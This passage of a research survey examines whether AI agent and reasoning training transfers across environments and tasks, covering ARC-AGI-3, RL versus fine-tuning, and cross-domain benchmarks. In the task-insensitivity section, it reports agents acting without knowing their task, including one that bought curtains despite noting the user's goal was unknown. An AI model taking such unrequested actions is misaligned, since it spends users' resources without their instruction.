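Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private set of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

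The 37-point difference is not purely an effect of the harness, because the lower score came from Astra's "max" reasoning setting and the higher one from "high". Still, an agent in a game with unknown rules needs to remember what its earlier actions revealed. It may work out a rule correctly and then fail because it no longer has the evidence or the reasoning behind it. The 62.7% score would be a poor estimate of how well the model can learn a new game when its memory works well.

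Results on the public games are weaker evidence that an agent can handle something new, because developers can study those games while designing it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system from July 2026, with a score of 100% on the public demonstration games. Tycho can build a program that models a game's rules, and it tests the program against what happens in the game before using it to plan. The method is sensible and general, but the score doesn't show how well it would work on the semi-private games.

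The semi-private games are new as individual games, but a model may have trained on others like them. Since the benchmark's release, anyone has been able to practise on the public games or write similar ones for training. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind, but outsiders who can't see its training data can't tell how much practice it had with the format.

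Some researchers now openly train on ARC-AGI-3. *The Trinity* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, includes it among 28 training benchmarks and holds out 18 others, including NetHack and two-player poker. Another ARC-AGI-3 game would be close to in-distribution for that system. NetHack counts as unseen, even though the game dates from 1987 and the web has extensive guides to it.

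## Does training in one environment help in another?

Two studies described earlier, both from early 2026, used reinforcement learning to train agents in one environment, then tested them in several others. Xi and colleagues found small gains in most of the other environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses in almost all of them.

### Two studies, two answers

| | Xi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
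|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, as released | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after some earlier training |
| Environments | WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI | WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban, ScienceWorld |
| Turn limit | 5 to 30 in training, 20 in every test | 15 in WebShop and Sokoban, 50 in the others |
| Prompt lists valid actions | In BabyAI only | In every environment |
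| Score | Success, with partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI | Success |

The next table shows the change in points for each of Xi and colleagues' agents. Each cell lists the 3-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second. Parentheses mark the training environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | (+72.6, +57.9) | +2.2, +2.1 | +4.0, +7.1 | +9.9, −2.4 | +9.1, +12.2 |
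| SearchQA | +7.7, +18.5 | (+18.1, +14.9) | +8.3, +1.6 | −1.1, −9.8 | +3.9, +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8, +9.7 | −1.5, +1.0 | (+59.4, +47.3) | −2.2, +4.9 | +1.9, +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6, +5.7 | −0.2, −1.6 | +10.4, +2.5 | (+78.6, +65.4) | +2.9, +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1, −18.3 | −1.0, −1.8 | +2.3, +5.6 | −8.7, +1.6 | (+24.7, +21.8) |

Outside the training environment, 28 of the 40 scores rose, but the average change was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Results depended heavily on the test environment, with all 16 scores rising in TextCraft and BabyAI, compared with 6 of 16 in SearchQA and ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI need little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent no hint how to correct itself.

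The agents' transcripts explain some of the transfer. In one WebShop task, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it wrote more flexible queries and picked the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld had not learned to refine its queries, and in SearchQA it repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

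The largest loss was the 7-billion-parameter model's drop in WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. But the smaller model trained with the same list and gained 13.1 points in WebShop, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues started from the two models described earlier, a Llama model briefly trained in WebShop and one fine-tuned mostly on ScienceWorld demonstrations. The table gives the changes from each, in that order. It has no ScienceWorld results for the first model, which almost never succeeded in that environment.

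| Trained in | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | (+23.6, +28.7) | −15.0, −4.9 | +0.3, −5.1 | –, −4.2 |
| ALFWorld | −19.2, −7.8 | (+47.2, +60.6) | +1.5, −4.3 | –, −8.0 |
| Sokoban | −19.4, −4.3 | −5.3, −1.9 | (+36.0, +35.7) | –, −5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | –, −2.5 | –, −2.1 | –, −2.1 | (–, +20.2) |

Held-out scores fell in 16 of 18 cases. The average change was −9.5 points from the first starting point and −4.4 from the second.

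The individual losses from the second starting point are uncertain. Every starting score is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that Liu and colleagues measured each one on 128 episodes. If so, the starting score of 18.0% in ScienceWorld has a standard error of 3.4 points, and a starting score that was high by chance would make all three agents tested there look worse. The average loss across the four environments is more certain, because it is a little over twice the standard error that comes from the starting scores.

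### Why the answers differ

Neither group tested the other's base model, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. The choice of environments explains part of it, since Xi and colleagues' most reliable gains were in TextCraft and BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues did not use. But the results also differ in the two environments both groups used. After training in ALFWorld, both Qwen models improved by about 6 points in WebShop, while the Llama models dropped by 19.2 and 7.8 points.

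The starting points probably matter more. The first Llama model had only just learned to use WebShop, where the released version almost never succeeded. Training in ALFWorld then reduced its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%, still far above the released model's rate. Xi and colleagues compared their agents with the released model, so by their standard this result would count as a gain.

Training in a second environment does not always weaken earlier skills this much. Xi and colleagues also trained a Qwen model fully in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.0. The Llama model's score may have fallen more because its WebShop training was so short, or because the base models differ.

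The harness could also contribute. Liu and colleagues' prompts list the valid actions in every environment, so their agents had less to gain from learning to write valid commands. Turn limits may matter too. Training on easy BabyAI tasks cut the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average BabyAI episode from 10.8 turns to 4.2. If an agent also takes fewer turns in ALFWorld, it will finish more tasks within Xi and colleagues' 20-turn limit, but the benefit would be smaller with a 50-turn limit. Running both released models with the same harness and turn limits would separate these explanations.

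### Richer states and harder planning

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that limit how much performance drops in other environments. They proposed two, which are how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the tasks require. They measured the first by the average number of characters in a state, and the second by the average length of an episode, counting each failure as 50 steps. The table compares these measures with the average held-out loss from the second starting point.

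| Trained in | Characters per state | Episode length | Gain in training environment | Average held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban have long states and long episodes, and training on them did the least damage. But with only four environments, this pattern could be due to chance. State length has a rank correlation of 0.4 with the held-out losses, and 9 of the 24 possible rankings of the environments would give a correlation at least that high. For episode length, the correlation is 0.6, and 5 of the 24 rankings would match or exceed it. Liu and colleagues also chose the two properties after seeing the results, and they describe the evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive".

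A simpler explanation is that agents that learn more in training also forget more. Gains in the training environment have a rank correlation of 0.8 with losses elsewhere. But the amount learned doesn't explain everything, because in the longer Sokoban run described earlier, the agent gained more in training than the ALFWorld agent and lost less elsewhere.

The longer Sokoban run weakens their best-known example. They stress that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved skill in ScienceWorld better than training on ALFWorld, which looks much more like ScienceWorld. Success in ScienceWorld was 13.0% after the standard Sokoban run and 10.0% after ALFWorld training. It was 9.7% after the longer Sokoban run, so the advantage disappeared once the Sokoban agent had learned as much as the ALFWorld agent.

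### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues tested whether richer states cause better transfer by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in about half of its training episodes. In ALFWorld they mentioned extra objects, such as a greasy jar. In WebShop they inserted made-up advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they described objects outside the reachable area. They did not change the goals, commands or rewards.

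The table gives average held-out success rates, in percent. The last two columns compare training with and without the added text.

| Starting point | Trained in | Before training | Without added text | With added text | Change, recalculated | Change, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 | +19.9% | +32.6% |
| First | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | +22.0% | +35.5% |
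| First | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 | +29.6% | +42.5% |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | +7.0% | +7.0% |
| Second | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 | +33.4% | +33.4% |
| Second | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 | +5.7% | +5.7% |

In the January 2026 version of the paper, the published changes for the first starting point do not match the values calculated from its own scores and formula. The corrected figures are smaller, but the added text still helped in all six comparisons. It lowered scores in the training environment by no more than 4 points. It reduced the losses, but every average stayed below its level before training.

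This is good evidence that irrelevant text helps, but weaker evidence that it helps because agents benefit from reading more. If so, the text should help most in ALFWorld, where states are about half as long as in the other environments. Instead, it helped most in Sokoban from the first starting point and in WebShop from the second, the two environments with the longest states. Perhaps the variety of the text matters more than its length, because an agent that sees random details come and go learns to ignore them. Adding the same long passage to every state would test this, because it would add length without variety.

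### Earlier fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without prior fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning first reduces later performance losses in the environments it covers but increases them in others. The fine-tuning data came from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop in a ratio of 19 to 3 to 1. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the WebShop success rate fell by 56% in relative terms without the fine-tuning and by 11% with it. Sokoban was not in the fine-tuning data, and after reinforcement learning in WebShop, its score rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without the fine-tuning but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

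The paper gives conflicting figures for one of these comparisons. The main results put the ALFWorld-trained agents' success in WebShop at 15.2% and 30.5%, but the comparison of starting points uses 10.8% and 17.8%. The second pair also appears elsewhere in the paper as the ALFWorld scores of WebShop-trained agents, so it may be a copying error. Fine-tuning looks more protective with the main figures than with the second pair.

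The ScienceWorld result fits the conclusion less well. ScienceWorld supplied over 80% of the fine-tuning data, but training in ALFWorld reduced success in ScienceWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, the largest relative loss from the second starting point.

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave only an action, without writing out their reasoning. Some scores in the training environment hardly changed, but scores elsewhere could fall sharply. An agent trained in ALFWorld from the second starting point succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. However, agents trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without reasoning. Liu and colleagues do not report how the starting models perform without reasoning, so some of the loss may come from acting without reasoning during the test rather than from what the agent learned in training.

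### Harder tasks and several environments

Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment is much stronger than transfer between environments. Besides the WebShop and TextCraft results described earlier, Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on easy ALFWorld tasks, which raised its score on hard ones from 21.4 to 89.7. Training on hard tasks raised it to 94.6. In SearchQA, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1, and training on hard tasks raised it little more, to 27.0.

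Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of ten comparisons. It worked well in BabyAI for both models, but in WebShop the larger model did better with a random mixture (86.5 compared with 83.0).

They then trained the larger model in two environments in turn, using all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

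The effects on environments outside the pair were much less predictable. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the score from 67.0 to 49.7, while the reverse order raised it to 76.3. The results of training in each environment alone therefore do not show how training in both will affect a third.

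Xi and colleagues attribute such order effects to difficulty. BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little, so training in BabyAI first resembles moving from easy to hard tasks. Compared with the opposite order, this order scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld, but 10.7 points lower in WebShop.

Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing their tasks from the start. This result is useful to a developer who needs an agent for those five, but training in all of them leaves none for an out-of-distribution test. In *LatentGym* (2026), agents trained in three environments and were tested in a held-out fourth, where their cumulative reward was 14% higher on average than the base model's. The gains were largest in two guessing games, Hangman (21%) and Number Guessing (20%).

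Other studies from 2026 also find that the match between environments matters. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six social environments and found that transfer was strongest between environments with similar interaction structures. Transfer was also very uneven, and training on a calendar task badly hurt performance in some of the other environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) used an easier test, with new combinations of familiar environments, and models of all three sizes improved.

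The choice of training tasks can affect transfer even between similar environments. In *State2State* (2026), reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld's own tasks transferred little to ALFWorld. Transfer was better when the agent was instead trained, for the same number of steps, to reach states found by exploration.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an environment will respond instead of choosing actions. Training only on terminal commands raised its prediction score by 14.2 points on terminal commands, 11.5 in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 in calls to external tools. The developers attribute this to general knowledge of how environments react. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had not practiced such predictions before, so the gains may come partly from learning what kind of answer to give.

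### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

All the agents in these comparisons learned through reinforcement learning (RL), which many researchers expect to transfer better than imitation. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known statement of this view in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

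In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, 7, 5 and 2, the model could make 24 under the training rule with 10 + 7 + 5 + 2. Under the test rule that sum is 25, so the model needed another solution, such as 11 × 2 + 7 − 5. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left".

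Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input by switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation in the rule tests. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the navigation rows with new rules, which give the share of correct steps.

| Change | Task | Start | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
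|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New rule | Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New rule | Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New rule | Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New appearance | Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New appearance | Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The pattern is consistent, but the slogan leaves out several conditions. Reinforcement learning failed without some fine-tuning first, because the base model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. It also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a heavily fine-tuned model. The gain also depended on how many times the card-playing model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

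Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training prompts caused much of the failure. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that asked for numbers instead. Success fell to nearly zero. They then ran a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game still accepted only the original words. The models did about as well as in ordinary Sokoban, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

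The instructions had never changed during training, so the models could learn the task without using them. When Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example, the models handled the numbered commands well. This fixes the problem, but it also changes the reference data, because the switch to numbers is one more renaming for a model already trained on thousands of them.

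Varied prompts did not help with larger grids or extra boxes. For those, Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the examples. Varied prompts and worked reasoning together matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. The reasoning came from a Qwen model that they had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The result shows that imitation can pass on a general method, but reinforcement learning helped produce that method.

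*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) warns that an agent fine-tuned on expert episodes may have learned the interface instead of the task, and that standard benchmarks may not reveal the difference. For models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap in generalization between SFT and RL.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. They trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on worked solutions hurt Gemma on every task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some and beat the reinforcement-learning versions on graduate-level science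 questions. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which probably made them easier for the smaller Qwen model to learn from.

They explain these results with a simplified model of reasoning, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let P₀ be the original model's probabilities, S the strategies that training favours for a new task, and M the strategies that work on it. After reinforcement learning, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

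P₀(S ∩ M) / P₀(S)

Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training removes C without changing the ratio of A to B. The chance of picking a working strategy then rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, on a new task where only B works, but falls from 0.2 to zero where only C works. Fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, so it is more likely to remove one needed for a later task.

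The trained Qwen model's answers partly support this account. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These may be rare strategies that training made more common, or new ones, which the simplified model does not allow.

### Continuing a routine after the task has changed

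An agent trained on varied instructions may still not follow them. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of episodes in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could ask what the task was, but they often acted without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop.

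Some of these actions are harmless, since looking around is useful for many tasks. But the agents acted more often when the history suggested an obvious next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when there was an obvious next step and 28.9% of the time when it still had a choice to make, such as where to take an object. In one WebShop episode, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was unknown, but it bought grey curtains after inferring that it must have had a reason for choosing them.

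The researchers then replaced the task with a different one, so that the next action in the original episode was now wrong. They fine-tuned seven models on ordinary episodes and measured how often each still chose the old action. In ALFWorld, the rate rose from 1–6% before training to 14–55% after. It rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Making a model restate the task before acting did not solve the problem. After writing that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, one model put the cellphone it was holding in a drawer.

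Frozen prompts can't explain this, because the task descriptions varied during training. Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that the history alone often predicts the expert's next action, so a model can imitate the expert without checking the task. In the terminal tests by Singh and colleagues, described earlier, the machine changed while the instruction stayed the same, and agents also had to give up a strategy that had worked before.

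In a test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised the rate of old actions from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Fine-tuning the same model led to a higher rate than reinforcement learning in ALFWorld (21.1%) but a much lower one in WebShop (8.6%). These results do not fit the claim that only fine-tuning leads to memorisation.

Their remedy for fine-tuning compares how well the model predicts the expert's response under the right task and under a similar wrong one. Let r be the prediction error under the wrong task divided by the error under the right one. A high r means that the task description matters to the prediction. Training adds a penalty when r falls below its starting value:

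penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log r_start − log r_now)

If r falls from 3 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21. With the penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average success on held-out task types and product categories rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Using random wrong tasks instead of similar ones gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the expert's response was already implausible under an unrelated task.

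A related change to reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success on held-out ALFWorld task types from 46.7% to 59.4%, with gains of about 4 points in ScienceWorld and WebShop. The researchers trained and tested each of these agents within a single environment, so the results do not show whether paying more attention to the task would also reduce the performance lost when an agent moves to a different environment.

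## Does skill carry from one kind of task to another?

In all of these environments, an agent acts in steps by writing text commands. Tests on mathematics, code or factual questions help show whether training improved skills that apply beyond this kind of task.

### Choosing the task families

The task families in a test suite should differ in the knowledge they require, the tools they offer, the form of the agent's actions and the way the scorer checks results. Adding more test sets does not guarantee variety. *R³L* (2026) tests agents on ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and six sets of mathematics problems. A simple average over all nine would mostly measure mathematics, so averaging within each family first is better.

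Comparing task families that share only some features helps to trace the cause of a gain. Contest programming and terminal work both require programming, but only terminal work takes many steps. If training on competition mathematics improves contest programming but not terminal work, the agent has probably become better at reasoning to a single answer, since better programming should have helped with both.

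The untrained model also needs a starting score that can rise or fall. On a multiple-choice test, that score should be at least what guessing would give. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Two studies trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems and then tested it on GPQA-Diamond. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 7.0% to 35.5%, and *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 23.5% to 34.3%.

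The trained models in the two studies scored almost the same, but the measured transfer is 28.5 points in one study and 10.8 in the other. In the study with the larger gain, the model scored 7% on four-option questions before training. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the scorer could read. Much of the larger gain therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

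### Where papers draw the line

Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) count four competition mathematics sets as in-domain, and GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam as out-of-domain. The subjects change, but the model still answers each question in a single response. Humanity's Last Exam also contains many mathematics questions, so the out-of-domain label fits the test as a whole better than it fits each question.

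Standard reinforcement learning raised GPQA-Diamond scores for both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, which went from 30.1% to 44.4%. It lowered their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, from 3.0% to 2.2% and from 4.4% to 3.8% respectively, though the low starting scores left little room for a larger fall. The researchers' own method, which uses a teacher model's guidance when all eight attempts at a problem fail, raised the scores on Humanity's Last Exam to 5.2% and 5.6%.

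The paper also reports results in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but for agents trained on those tasks. These results show that the training method works for several kinds of task, not that mathematics training helps with household chores. Hao and colleagues also use "cross-task generalization" in this sense, for a search-agent training method that they applied afresh to mathematics problems. To show that skill transfers, researchers must test the same trained weights on both kinds of task.

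Some papers specify more clearly how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports separate scores for 13 task types used in training, ten withheld types from the same puzzle collection, and outside benchmarks. Others, such as *TSRL* (2026), use AIME only to check that training on other tasks has not damaged an agent's reasoning.

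### Training only on mathematics

Huan and colleagues, whose transferability index appeared earlier, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning solutions generated by a larger Qwen model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | What it asks for | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
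|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programs | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Questions about plans | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
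| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, while fine-tuning raised the scores for mathematics, science and planning but lowered the rest. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, but the model's individual scores average 51.0, which is 5.7 points above the fine-tuned model's average.

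The planning result is weak evidence about agents. The researchers used only ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, so the model chose among answers about a plan and never had to carry one out. The model's starting score was also very low for a multiple-choice test, which again suggests it had trouble with the answer format.

Format may explain some of the losses too. Guessing would often give the right answer on HaluEval, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the fine-tuned model rarely answered in the required form. Huan and colleagues found that this model carried its mathematical style into other tasks. When asked to write a resignation email, it produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including several instances of "Wait", while the reinforcement-learning model produced 14 such tokens.

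In a comparison of published models, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative transferability index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The models also differ in training data and starting points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems and found that, on many tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. When they added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but not at every other task.

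Their transcripts include a plausible case of transfer from mathematics to code. One programming problem requires finding where one pattern occurs within a certain distance of another. The original model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, the model used binary search, which is usually much faster on long lists, in 11 of 16 attempts. The original model had probably already learned binary search, so the training may have made it more likely to use it.

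### Which domains gain from others

Mathematics might be an unusually good or bad source of general skill. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each domain separately, and on all 18,000 together.

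The model improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains. It improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better, though the mixture contained six times as many examples as each single-domain set.

The researchers suggest that the models had already learned plenty of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and that almost any reasoning practice could help them use it. But the researchers did not measure how much of each domain was in the pretraining data, and the difficulty of the tests is another possible explanation. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped much less with AIME and LiveCodeBench than with easier tests. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its average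 score on the test tasks, which is a form of the oracle selection described earlier.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training on mixed mathematics problems and after training on mostly hard ones.

| Test | Mixed problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
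| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on hard problems made the model better at mathematics but worse at writing short programs. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have chosen the hard problems and missed the decline in programming.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained models of the same two sizes on their full collection of about 92,000 examples from all six domains. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on a type of logic puzzle included in its training, compared with about 1% for two models trained on mathematics. It was not the best of the four models compared on either IFEval or LiveBench, two tests outside the six domains. The 32-billion-parameter model led its two competitors on both tests, though its lead over one of them on IFEval was only 0.2 points.

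### From single answers to work in many steps

None of these tests requires an agent to act, observe the result and continue. Yuan and colleagues tested whether skill in mathematics carries over to tasks that do, by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and then running it in ALFWorld and WebShop. Two other versions also practised Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. One was rewarded only for winning. For the other, a solver program scored every move, giving +1 for a move it recommended, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one.

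The version trained with a score for every move did best in both ALFWorld and WebShop. It also had the highest average on seven tests of general reasoning, at 52.8%, compared with 51.3% for the other game-trained version and 49.3% for mathematics alone. Practice at acting in steps seems to add something that mathematics lacks, though part of the advantage could come from extra training, because the games were added to the same amount of mathematics.

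*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, reaches a similar conclusion. An early version had trained on difficult reasoning problems but not on tool use. After both models received the same introductory training in agent tasks, it did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. Adding transcripts of tool use to pretraining closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning became more stable and reached higher scores. The comparison of pretraining with and without tool use is stronger evidence than the comparison with Qwen, because the two base models differ in many ways.

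Training on office tasks can also improve an agent's coding. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 such tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. None was a software-engineering task, though some used a terminal. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out tasks of the same kind, from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

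SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to only two or three tasks. After training, the agent ran formal tests in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and software, so this habit could plausibly explain the transfer.

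Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, because the model first imitated 3,000 successful transcripts from another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have learned some of its new habits from them. The researchers, who work for the training-data supplier Surge AI, ran the full training only once.

A later experiment from the same company shows that skill transfers much more easily within one family of tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning alone to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks passed, or zero if the agent broke something that had worked before. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which requires larger features than the training tasks did, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, which requires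 hours of work in an unfamiliar harness, the agent completed five of 20 projects, up from one.

All six benchmarks cover software and terminal work, so these gains are little evidence of whether skill carries over to mathematics or household tasks. The baselines are also uncertain by several points. The published DeepSWE score for the untrained model was 31.0%, but the researchers' own run with the same harness gave 26.5%.

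### Why scores rise together

Across different models, scores on different benchmarks often rise together. This makes it possible to combine them into one number, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, then finds the values that best fit the scores:

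expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. If α_b is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score about 73%. Because the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch can compare models that took different tests, if enough tests overlap. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

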